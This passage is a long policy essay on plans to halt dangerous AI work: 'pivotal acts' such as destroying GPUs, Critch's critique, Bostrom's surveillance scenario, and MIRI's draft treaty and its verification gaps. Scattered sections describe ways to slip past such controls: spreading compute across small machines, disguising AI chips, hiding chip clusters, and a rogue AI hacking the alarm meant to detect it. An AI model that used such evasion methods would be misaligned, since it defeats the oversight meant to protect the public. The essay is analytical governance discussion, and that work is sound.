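If the machines melted the world's GPUs once and then stopped, they would only delay a dangerous AI. Suppose somebody was about to have enough computing power to build one when this happened, and better algorithms halve the amount required every year. If a fraction r of the world's computing power survives, the delay is log₂(1/r) years. If the surviving stock also doubles every year as people rebuild, the delay is half as long.

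| Computing power destroyed | Delay if nobody rebuilds | Delay if the stock doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99 per cent | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 99.9 per cent | 10 years | 5 years |

The real delay might be longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. But each further tenfold cut in computing power adds the same few years, so a single round of destruction can't delay rival projects indefinitely, and the machines would have to keep working.

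They would also have to know what to destroy. AI can run on ordinary processors (CPUs), though usually less efficiently than on GPUs, and one commenter recalled research in which a group of CPUs had competed with the GPUs of its time. He also expected chip designers to study how the machines identified forbidden chips and build an AI chip that looked permitted. To guard against such workarounds, the operators might have to destroy many more computers, including those that run supply chains and hospitals.

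A limit on computing power has similar problems. Another commenter asked why building an AI that destroys anything able to do more than 10^15 operations a second, "except humans, of course", would be much easier than alignment. The exception matters because Carlsmith's estimate puts the human brain at about that level. People could also evade the limit by spreading work over many small computers. A thousand machines, each at a tenth of the limit, would together have a hundred times the permitted power, though slow connections would waste much of it.

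Yudkowsky agreed that the operators might need "additional moves" to keep their advantage, and said that anyone with such an AI could make them. That is probably true, but each further move extends the operators' control over other people's property. Military equipment also contains GPUs, and destroying another country's military equipment is an act of war.

### Governments and the team

A small company that melted the world's GPUs would immediately have enemies. One commenter expected the nearest government to arrest the team, confiscate the AI and make the team use it for other purposes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that a near-monopoly on aligned general AI might give people far more power than any present technology could. The prospect of gaining that power would strongly tempt a government to seize the AI.

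Yudkowsky answered that machines able to find and melt every GPU could easily melt other things too, or threaten to, so the team might be able to defend itself. But he said he did not see how anyone would get into this position in a world like the present one. He did not expect the owners of the big AI laboratories, or the governments of the countries where they work, to knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. The most likely route he could name was for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to form a secret team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. The commenter thought a small state would be a poor protector because it would face legal and diplomatic pressure over the destroyed property, and because several larger states would want to take the AI.

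Yudkowsky concluded that solving alignment would still leave a political problem, which looks "a lot less impossible" but which he does not know how to solve. This is a serious gap in the plan. A commenter worried that the world might be lost even if alignment succeeded, because nobody had worked on the politics.

Several commenters conclude that the team would have to become a world government, whether or not it wanted to. It would have to keep people in every country from rebuilding until alignment was solved, even though many of them would not understand why. It would also have to keep every army from attacking it and decide which computers hospitals, banks and air forces could use. A group that did this permanently, everywhere and by force would have the central powers of a state. A critic in the 2023 discussion added that the society enforcing such a ban would have to be more stable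 than any state in history.

### Critch's objection to the intention

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that the plan would do harm long before anyone could carry it out. He is concerned with AI developers who intend to shut down their competitors by force, though not necessarily with violence. They might hack into rivals' computers and delete their data, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flood the media with campaigns against them, or demonstrate a dangerous ability and tell them to stop "or else".

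Such a developer would have trouble hiring, because it would need employees who could at least tolerate being at odds with the rest of the world. These employees would distrust other institutions, which would become reluctant to work with them. As the team grew, its members would begin to distrust each other, and a new recruit with conventional opinions might look like a traitor. If they ever got a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before rivals could stop them or prepare a defence. Critch later added that the head of the company would also have reason to fear the employees, since a person willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might steal a copy of the AI.

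Rivals would also find out about the plan, because people change jobs and talk. They would race harder to avoid living under somebody else's pivotal act, and some might fear for their physical safety. Frightened and hurried developers take more risks, so the plan could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Critch bases this argument on his judgement of how people behave and offers no data, but the danger he describes closely resembles the danger that rivals will attack a state that seems about to gain a decisive advantage.

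He also thinks the argument for the plan is mistaken, because the people who build an AI need not be the ones who stop everyone else. He accepts its supporters' claims that general AI could cause human extinction and that if the first safe project lets others continue, one of them will probably do so. But he rejects their conclusion that the first project should use its AI to destroy the others' hardware. He expects a company to develop other surprising abilities on the way to general AI. It can show them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and those outsiders can then help to regulate the technology.

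Critch does want humanity to have ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He could imagine using them against an AI that had escaped onto the internet, or against a country that was developing one irresponsibly. He objects to AI developers planning to build and use them. Keeping them out of developers' hands would remove much of the fear between companies, but anyone who used them against a country would still be attacking a state, and would need the power to get away with it.

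A participant in the 2023 discussion recalled the blogger Scott Alexander's view that people probably should not build an organisation around a pivotal act, but that someone who finds they can perform one should do it. The reasoning was that this person is unlikely to be decades ahead of others, so somebody else will soon be able to kill everyone. A critic answered that if every developer reasons this way, they will all race to be first, and the most reckless will probably win. The participant replied that if governments had coordinated well, nobody would be in a position to perform such an act.

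### The failure to ban dangerous virus research

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that outsiders would help. Governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which changes viruses in ways that can make them more infectious or deadly, even though some people suspect it caused the Covid-19 pandemic. Wentworth asked Critch why a demonstration of dangerous AI would lead the world's governments to work together to stop it when they had not managed to stop gain-of-function research.

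In the discussion below *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Wentworth added that Critch had listed difficulties for a group acting alone but had not tried to show that they were as great as the difficulty of getting every major government to act. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act without the intentions that lead up to it, and that nobody can build a project capable of such an act without first causing fear and panic in other institutions. This is a good reason to consider the harm done during preparation, but it does not answer Wentworth's comparison, because a plan that does a lot of harm can still be more likely to work than one that depends on worldwide agreement.

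Other commenters questioned whether the comparison with virus research was a good guide. One pointed out that in 1945 nobody could have explained exactly how governments would avoid destroying the world with nuclear weapons, yet they have avoided it so far. Another thought that governments had partly succeeded in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, even though this was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research, which they had failed to do.

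AI is harder to ban than many weapons because it is very profitable and useful, while many weapons cost money to maintain. A secret AI project could also be harder to detect. Governments take time to agree, too. They signed the treaty to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, 13 years after scientists first warned about them, but in Yudkowsky's scenario the leading developer has perhaps six months to two years. Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky on much else, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the world might respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed about the danger.

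Events since 2022 have somewhat supported Critch's view. About a year after his comment, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose some credit for it, because the world had come slightly closer to stopping work on more capable AI, though he still did not expect a ban. American policy on virus research has also changed. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports that the government issued a new framework for risky research in May 2024, and that a ban by executive action was likely under President Trump. In May 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments. But the order covers only US government funding, and Wentworth had asked about joint action by all the major powers.

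By September 2026 some AI developers were asking for outside restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and want governments and rivals to impose limits on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Critch had hoped that evidence would persuade neutral outsiders. So far it has at least persuaded some developers, but they still depend on others to act.

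### Pivotal processes

Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe, but he takes it as a reason not to look for a single actor. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he separates the result from the way people reach it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it.

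He thinks a process is safer because the world changes piece by piece and people can respond to each step. He also thinks it is easier in some ways, since it does not alarm everyone or require a laboratory of people willing to act like villains. He admits that it involves many difficult coordination problems and does not predict that humanity will solve them.

Yudkowsky replied by asking about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters. Somebody would have to monitor every computer on Earth and decide what to do about countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's plan sounded milder only because it was vaguer. His criticism of the example is fair, because although dividing the construction among many countries would make the system more legitimate, it would still have to work inside countries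 that had not agreed to it.

An engineer in the same discussion thought the emitters would probably be missiles with explosive warheads. A false alarm could then trigger a missile strike, and the target would be a nuclear power if the suspected AI was in China or Russia. Another participant argued that a determined AI could defeat the alarm, because only computers could do so much monitoring, and software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would be complex enough to hack. The engineer replied that people can build systems that are almost impossible to hack, with fixed programs and very few connections, but he could not say how such a system would recognise a rogue AI.

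A process can also have a simpler aim than an automatic defence. An essay described in Axios' *First look* (2026) calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo wants the companies to publish everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), so that outside groups can check their work. MIRI now also campaigns for a treaty. These plans give no single company the power to stop the rest, but they depend on the agreement between governments that Wentworth doubted.

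### Whether the concept misleads

The critic who wanted to drop the term "pivotal act" also called it a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is actually harder. Here the messy problem is reducing the risk from AI, which has many partial solutions, and the tidy one is finding a single act that ends the risk, which may be impossible. The critic thought that looking for such an act also encourages people to divide AI systems into those strong enough for a pivotal act and those that are not, and then to dismiss any safety tool that works only on the weaker ones, even if it would help with systems in between.

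The defender answered that the tidy problem is no harder than the original, but its difficulty is easier to see because people have to describe a sequence of events instead of hoping that many vague efforts will add up. In the 2023 discussion, a critic described a pivotal act as handing power to a new AI and letting it do whatever it thought best. A defender similarly replied that the concept is meant to prevent this by making developers say in advance what they want the AI to do. The concept has worked well for questioning other people's plans, but Yudkowsky has not publicly answered the same question, since he withholds the act he considers easiest.

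### Pressure from inside the winning group

Even shutting down all rivals might not give the winners much time. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes a hypothetical group that keeps improving a method for enhancing its members' intelligence, testing each new version on only a quarter of them in case it has side effects. The group then builds a limited AI that uploads the members, keeps them sane and permanently removes the threat from every other project. They can take as long as they like to design a final AI that will reorganise the world, and a majority can vote to launch it or to take away a member's vote.

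The most recently enhanced members then realise that the latest enhancement has changed their values. The others could find out at any moment and exclude them from decisions. If they want any say in the final AI, they have to get it launched soon, and as the cleverest people in the group they may be able to persuade the rest. They could honestly argue that waiting is dangerous, because the next round of enhancement might change people's values even more. The group might then launch an old design that nobody had studied properly. For years, nobody noticed that one published proposal for an AI's goals would have given extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

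This scenario depends on many details, but an ordinary referendum could produce the same pressure. Suppose the public can launch the final AI by a two-thirds vote, and 70 per cent support a particular design. If support falls by one percentage point a year, its supporters have a little over three years before they lose the power to launch it. They may choose to launch it before they have finished checking it. A government that expected to lose the next election would be in a similar position. Shutting down rival projects would not remove these deadlines, because they come from disagreements among the people in charge.

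### A demonstration instead of a shutdown

In 2025 a campaigner who works to inform the public about AI risk argued that the usual examples of pivotal acts focus too much on hardware and too little on people and institutions. If somebody burned every GPU, or secretly altered them all so they couldn't train AI, people would want to build new ones. The AI would have to suppress them permanently, which he saw as the real pivotal act, and an AI able to do that would not need to touch the chips.

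He proposed what he called a "gentle foom". "Foom" is slang for an AI very rapidly becoming superintelligent. An aligned AI on the verge of superintelligence would harmlessly demonstrate its abilities and tell the world that the next such AI might kill everybody, but that regulation could prevent this. Then it would switch itself off and leave people to choose.

This plan avoids both permanent suppression and the need for a team to govern the world. But it requires an AI that is on the verge of superintelligence and would reliably switch itself off, so the hardest part of alignment would have to be solved first. It also leaves nobody to enforce the choice. A convincing demonstration would frighten people into supporting regulation, but it would also show every government what it could gain by secretly building its own AI. Within a year of Hiroshima, governments were discussing international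 control of atomic energy, and about three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

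## Detecting and stopping forbidden work worldwide

A demonstration of dangerous AI might persuade governments to forbid further work, but someone would still have to find the people who carried on. Anyone who shut down rival projects by force would face the same task. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked how much surveillance it would take to protect the world from its own inventions. His argument covers any technology that could destroy civilisation, including AI.

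### The vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

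Bostrom's main example is an atomic bomb that anyone could make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found they could release the same energy by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could close the physics departments, but the unemployed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out and talk. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity while police raid private homes.

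The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
2. States have no reliable way to solve problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake.
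3. People and governments have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This is a much lower threshold than existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

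He considers several milder remedies. Governments could keep a discovery secret, but other scientists would make it again. They could restrict the materials, unless these were already widely available. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, and one laboratory's caution does not stop the others. He thinks a general solution would need both "preventive policing", which stops individuals before they act, and global governance, which restrains states. A bomb that is easy to make would mainly require policing. A weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first would require global governance, because a government with perfect control over its own citizens could still attack its neighbours. An engineered plague that is cheap to make might require both, since one country that refused to monitor its laboratories could endanger all the others.

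Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of this argument, a single superpower that could impose protection on everyone in an emergency would work as well as a world institution. A successful pivotal act by a small group would have much the same result.

### The freedom tag

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. He chose the Orwellian name on purpose. The system works in four steps:

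1. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound.
2. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
3. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station.
4. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide a person's identity until it is needed for an investigation. Other software and human supervisors monitor the officers.

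Bostrom calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output if it cost about $140 per person per year. He gives the $140 as a condition, without an itemised budget. He expects the price to fall as cameras, data transmission, storage and computing get cheaper and AI analysis improves. For 8 billion people, the total would be $1.12 trillion a year, or 38 cents per person per day, and would have to cover staff as well as all this technology. One hour of an officer's attention per person per year, at $20 an hour, would use a seventh of the money. Video at one megabit per second would produce about 4 terabytes per person per year, so the operators would probably have to delete most of it quickly. Bostrom thinks the system could still save money overall by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

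He does not recommend building it. He offers the vulnerable world as one reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, and says that a full judgement would have to weigh this against other considerations, including the danger of tyranny. He adds that the system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of warning. Governments could build it early and leave it switched off, but that would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". As a first step, he suggests narrower measures in the most dangerous fields, such as tracking biotechnology equipment and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff.

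### Objections

Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that many people believe small groups can do more and more damage, but that he had yet to see anyone show this trend with data. He also cited the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", and worried that planning around very unlikely disasters would likewise produce bad policy. A black ball could arrive without any earlier trend, so the missing data do not refute Bostrom, but they make it hard to say how much freedom people should give up for protection, because surveillance would certainly reduce freedom and nobody can estimate its benefit.

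*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would cause one and could not be deterred. Most of them would presumably lack the skill or patience, but he assumes a technology that needs little of either. The essay also questions whether technological development has to continue. The hypothesis explicitly applies only if it does, so people could escape the danger by stopping work on particular technologies. They would then need a way to detect anyone who broke the ban.

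Another essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, criticises the case for surveillance and global government. A reader pointed out that the essay had presented Bostrom's idea as a complete plan, when he had offered only one consideration in its favour, and the author agreed.

The number of malicious people matters less for superintelligence than for bombs or plagues, because somebody who builds a dangerous AI may want money, power or a cure for disease and believe that the AI is safe. A monitor would therefore have to watch many ordinary researchers and companies, though for now they need far more equipment than a lone bomber would.

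### False alarms and missed projects

Any system that watches billions of people will miss some forbidden work and flag some innocent people. If its software wrongly flags one person in a million each day, a population of 8 billion would produce 8,000 false alarms a day. If each alarm takes an officer an hour to check, a thousand officers working eight hours a day could keep up. At an error rate of one person in a thousand, there would be 8 million false alarms a day, and checking them would take a million officers.

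Even the smaller number would make the job very hard to do well. The officers would check about 2.9 million false alarms a year. If there were ten real plots a year, an officer who checked eight alarms a day would see a real one about once in 160 years of work. Staff who never see a real case tend to stop looking carefully.

Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With ten plots a year, that would allow 1,000 wrongful imprisonments a year. To stay within that limit, the officers would have to clear all but one in every 2,900 false alarms without releasing a single plotter.

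Missed projects are worse, because a single one may end civilisation. If the monitors have a 1 per cent chance each year of missing one that does, civilisation has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century (0.99^100).

| Yearly chance of missing a fatal project | Chance of surviving 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 99 per cent | 97 per cent | 90 per cent |
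| 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 74 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 60 per cent | 21 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

Even keeping the risk to 1 per cent a year would be difficult. If people started ten such projects every year, the monitors would have to catch 999 out of every 1,000. They could miss fewer by setting the software to flag more activity, but this would raise more false alarms. The table also shows that an annual risk that would probably be fatal over a century can be tolerable during a ten-year halt, if researchers use that time to solve alignment.

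### What outsiders can see

The chance of missing a project depends on what it looks like from outside, and data centres are the easiest to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, estimates how hard it would be to find AI chip clusters of different sizes, measured in Nvidia H100s. Each H100 uses about 700 watts, similar to an average American home. The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations.

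| Number of H100s | Power used by the chips | Time to reach the banned level | Ease of finding them | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 2.8 hours | easy | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | probably fairly easy | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | unclear | day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | perhaps quite difficult | day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | difficult | year 2 |

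Satellites can pick out the largest sites by their size, heat and power lines. Inspectors could also visit places that use suspicious amounts of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. Smaller groups of chips leave fewer physical traces, so investigators would rely on sales records, interviews and informers. For most sizes of site, the chips are expected to be registered just before they could finish a banned run. But the largest sites could finish one within hours of the treaty taking effect, so governments would have to put inspectors there beforehand.

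Molecular factories would be much harder to find because, as Bradbury had pointed out, people could do the work on a very small scale. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), note that the equipment could also have ordinary uses, so an inspector would have to check at the molecular level what a laboratory was making. They expect engineered diseases to present nearly the same problem. As a warning, they point to the illegal drug trade, which still moves goods and money on an enormous scale after governments have fought it for decades.

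Once self-replicating machines began to multiply, their heat would reveal them, but perhaps too late to stop them. On Freitas's assumption about heat, a tonne of machines that doubled every day would give off less heat than a data centre with 2,000 H100s. Two and a half days later, there would be nearly six tonnes of machines, giving off as much heat as a data centre with 10,000 H100s, which intelligence agencies could probably find. The agencies would then have very little time to respond.

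Uploads would be hard to hide while they needed ordinary chips, because the chips for one upload running at human speed would draw 7 to 28 megawatts, if the 2026 memo's estimate is right. Scanning a brain quickly would take thousands of microscopes, which would also be hard to hide. But a data centre full of uploads would look like any other from outside, so inspectors would have to know what its computers were doing. Better chips would also shrink the equipment.

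Watching individuals would help less with software than with bombs. A freedom officer might recognise someone assembling an explosive, but would probably not understand a page of unfamiliar code. No method can predict what every program will do. Inspectors could require methods they already understand, as MIRI's draft does for medium-sized training runs, but only at sites they know about.

### Watchers who watch one another

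Peterson and colleagues, writing for the Foresight Institute, looked for a way to monitor molecular weapons without giving one organisation control over everyone. They distinguish three ways to organise surveillance. A government can watch the public, which they think tends to lead to abuse. Everyone can watch everyone else, including the government, which limits abuse but destroys privacy. The third, which they prefer, is a network of automatic monitors that reveal nothing to any person unless somebody breaks a rule that people agreed on beforehand.

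William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, began an early experiment with this idea, a programme called Thinthread that filtered data and encrypted information about individuals. Analysts could read that information only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled Thinthread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later adopted a similar system without those protections. The episode suggests that the idea was workable, but also that an organisation can easily drop the safeguards when it owns the whole system.

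In the authors' plan, many parties would therefore own the monitors, and the monitors would watch one another. If one malfunctioned or broke the rules, the others would immediately take physical action against it. Anyone could inspect the design, and all parties would switch the system on at the same moment. This is a version of Drexler's active shields. The authors think engineers could model the system long before anyone could build it, which would give countries time to agree on it.

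The same head start is also dangerous, because once the designs exist, whoever can build the machines first may attack instead of waiting for the others. The authors write that they see "no simple answer" to this.

The plan also needs computers that nobody can hack, since an attacker who controlled enough monitors would control the world's police. According to the paper, researchers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but companies have built a multi-trillion-dollar industry on less secure foundations and have little reason to start again. The paper's best example of a secure system is seL4, a small operating-system core. Engineers have proved mathematically that it is secure, assuming the hardware behaves as described, and it survived a full-scale test attack.

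Open monitoring would spread control more widely than a freedom-tag system run by one government. But the finished network would still have what the paper calls "an effective monopoly of force", so people would have to trust its rules even if they did not have to trust any one owner.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's plan relies on states and covers only AI. Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council sets policy. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can act only if they agree. A technical body tracks chips, checks how people use them and decides which research is dangerous. In an emergency its director can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

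The draft would let anyone train a model with up to 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to hand over their code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs above 10^24 would be illegal, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology. Nobody can recall the powerful models already released, so the draft also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. These limits would stop work that was routine in 2025, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

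Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to go into a registered facility within 120 days. This deadline conflicts with the draft's estimate that finding the smallest groups would take until the second year. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. They have to give 14 days' notice before moving any, and they may destroy them only under supervision, so that nobody can hide a chip and claim to have destroyed it. An unregistered group of chips would be a violation in itself, as a national uranium mine would have been under the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

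The technical body can track new chips from the factory to the data centre because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Members may buy chips freely from one another but would normally refuse to sell to countries outside the treaty, which gives those countries a reason to join.

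Inspectors then have to make sure that registered chips run existing AI models rather than train new ones. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, because with 2025 methods training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off. Inspectors already do comparable work in the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and the American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial power plant.

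The most unusual clauses restrict research on better ways to train general AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. MIRI regrets these restrictions but thinks that limits on chips would fail without them. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so governments could realistically watch the most important people.

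Intelligence agencies would look for violations, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and cancel any contract that required their silence. A country could also ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

If talks fail to settle a dispute, the council can demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. A member may also sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of anyone who seems to be building a superintelligence. It must announce its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not take territory or overthrow the government. Other members promise not to retaliate. A country can leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large groups of chips. The remaining members may still attack it if it later starts forbidden work.

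The treaty's greatest weakness is its voting rules. A surprise inspection needs the agreement of the whole council, so the United States could block an inspection of an American site and China could block one of a Chinese site. Either could also veto a condemnation of its own airstrike. Baruch had tried to remove the veto for this reason. MIRI's treaty relies instead on each country's spies and its freedom to act alone. This may deter cheating, but the treaty would make little difference in a serious dispute between its two strongest members.

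For every other country, the arrangement would look much more like rule by a monopoly. Two states would set the limits, and a country that refused to join would lose access to chips and could face attack.

### Gaps in verification

MIRI's researchers believed in 2025 that the treaty would work if governments adopted it immediately, but they called research on AI verification "nascent". One gap is in finding chips that a state has deliberately hidden. In the draft, they estimated that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Sales records would not show where these were, and a government that wanted to hide them would not help inspectors look.

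Monitoring devices built into the chips would reduce the need for inspectors, but existing chips cannot resist tampering by a capable state. In a 2024 study, Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that developing adequate devices would take two to five years. A year later, MIRI researchers knew of no significant progress, so they did not shorten the estimate. Until such devices exist, inspectors have to be on site or the chips have to be switched off.

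Inspectors would also find it much harder to tell what a finished AI is being used for than whether somebody is training a new one. The draft mostly allows people to run existing models because, in August 2025, these did not seem able to speed up the creation of a superintelligence very much. Models have improved greatly since then. If they can do a large share of AI research, inspectors will have to check what people ask the models to do, and MIRI's researchers do not know how difficult that would be.

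Better algorithms would gradually make all the limits too loose. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a run of 10^22 operations would produce as capable a model after about four years as a run of 10^24 did at the start. Sixteen chips can do the smaller run in a week, and nobody would need permission for it. After eight years, 16 chips could do what 100,000 did at the start. If a ban on research cut the rate of progress to a tenth, the four years would become about forty. But a team working on a completely different kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, and the draft admits that such a team could escape notice.

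### Law and diplomacy

A treaty with airstrikes as a last resort still depends on force. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) opens with P. J. O'Rourke's remark that taxes rest on violence, because someone who refuses to pay, refuses the fine and then tries to escape from jail will be shot. As a child, Yudkowsky concluded that all government is violence, even if some of it is rightful. In 1999 he wanted the first company with molecular manufacturing to conquer the world. He now thinks there is an important distinction between two kinds of violence.

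The legal approach has a practical advantage over conquest because people know beforehand what is forbidden and what the consequences are, so a government that complies can expect others to leave it alone. If a group secretly prepares to melt its rivals' chips, the rivals have no way to comply. The advantage depends on the law being clear and on its enforcers following it, and the veto in MIRI's draft makes both less certain.

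Current diplomacy is far from such a treaty. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to reach an agreement called the Manchester Compact. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

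EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists the compact's main requests as human intervention, incident reports and independent safety checks. These resemble the early steps in MIRI's plan, which begins with joint declarations and information exchanges and limits training only after governments have tested ways to verify compliance. The compact could therefore help build trust without stopping anyone from developing a superintelligence.

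More might be necessary, because Britain's AI Security Institute sees serious weaknesses in today's ways of keeping AI safe and warns that nobody can yet show they will hold up as AI grows more capable (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

### What a treaty needs and what a monopoly needs

A treaty needs the consent of the strongest rivals. Their leaders have to fear the technology more than they fear each other and let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, it would delay superintelligence by about six months, until the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain anyone else, they might gain a couple of years. A treaty therefore has to cover nearly everyone, and it has to survive changes of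 government in every major member.

A monopolist can start as soon as the technology works, without anyone's consent. But it needs a lead over everyone else, enough secrecy to keep rivals from attacking while it prepares, and a way to overcome nuclear weapons. A treaty needs none of these and can work between countries with equal technology. Its members may accept it because none of them expects to win a race.

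The greatest practical difference between enforcing a ban by treaty and by conquest is who helps with detection. Governments that have joined a treaty can order companies to hand over sales records, send their own police to look for chips and protect employees who report secret projects. A conqueror would have to find the same projects in countries where officials, companies and scientists might all be helping to hide them, and could make up for this only with far better surveillance.

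## Abuse of the monopoly and the problem of giving it up

A party strong enough to stop dangerous work everywhere could also force people to do almost anything else. Some writers think the world should accept that risk, at least for a time, because unrestrained competition would be worse.

### The case for a guardian

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argues that only a singleton could stop competition from destroying what people value. Evolution favours the traits that leave the most descendants. So far, these have included some that people value, since humour, art and play may have helped our ancestors attract mates and allies. Bostrom thinks this overlap could end once minds run on computers and can copy and edit themselves.

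In one of his scenarios, uploads replace parts of their own minds with standard software that does the same work more cheaply, until nothing conscious is left. In another they stay conscious but work all the time, because uploads that spend time on friendship or music earn less and make fewer copies. This could happen even if nearly everyone refused to change. If one upload in a million gave up leisure, and its descendants multiplied 2 per cent a year faster than everyone else's, they would be half the population after about 700 years, or after 13 years if the advantage were 2 per cent a week.

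As with Shulman's superorganisms, a ban in one country would not be enough, and only an authority without rivals could set the terms of competition for everyone. The argument gives no reason to expect that authority to use its power well, and Bostrom writes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The argument also concerns a world that already has uploads, so there may be no need for a singleton until uploads are close.

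MIRI's case for a stable period is more urgent. A MIRI researcher has argued that nobody could work out humanity's ultimate values and build them into a machine in the months or few years before somebody else built a dangerous AI. An AI that got those values 95 per cent right might cause far more suffering than a limited AI with a flaw of similar size. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), also wants humanity to make itself safe and then take as long as it needs to decide its future, although his "long reflection" does not depend on a single ruler.

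A guardian might not make reflection easy. People would have to be free to conclude that it was doing harm or should already have stepped down, and it would have more reason to discourage these conclusions than any others.

### How tyrannies have ended

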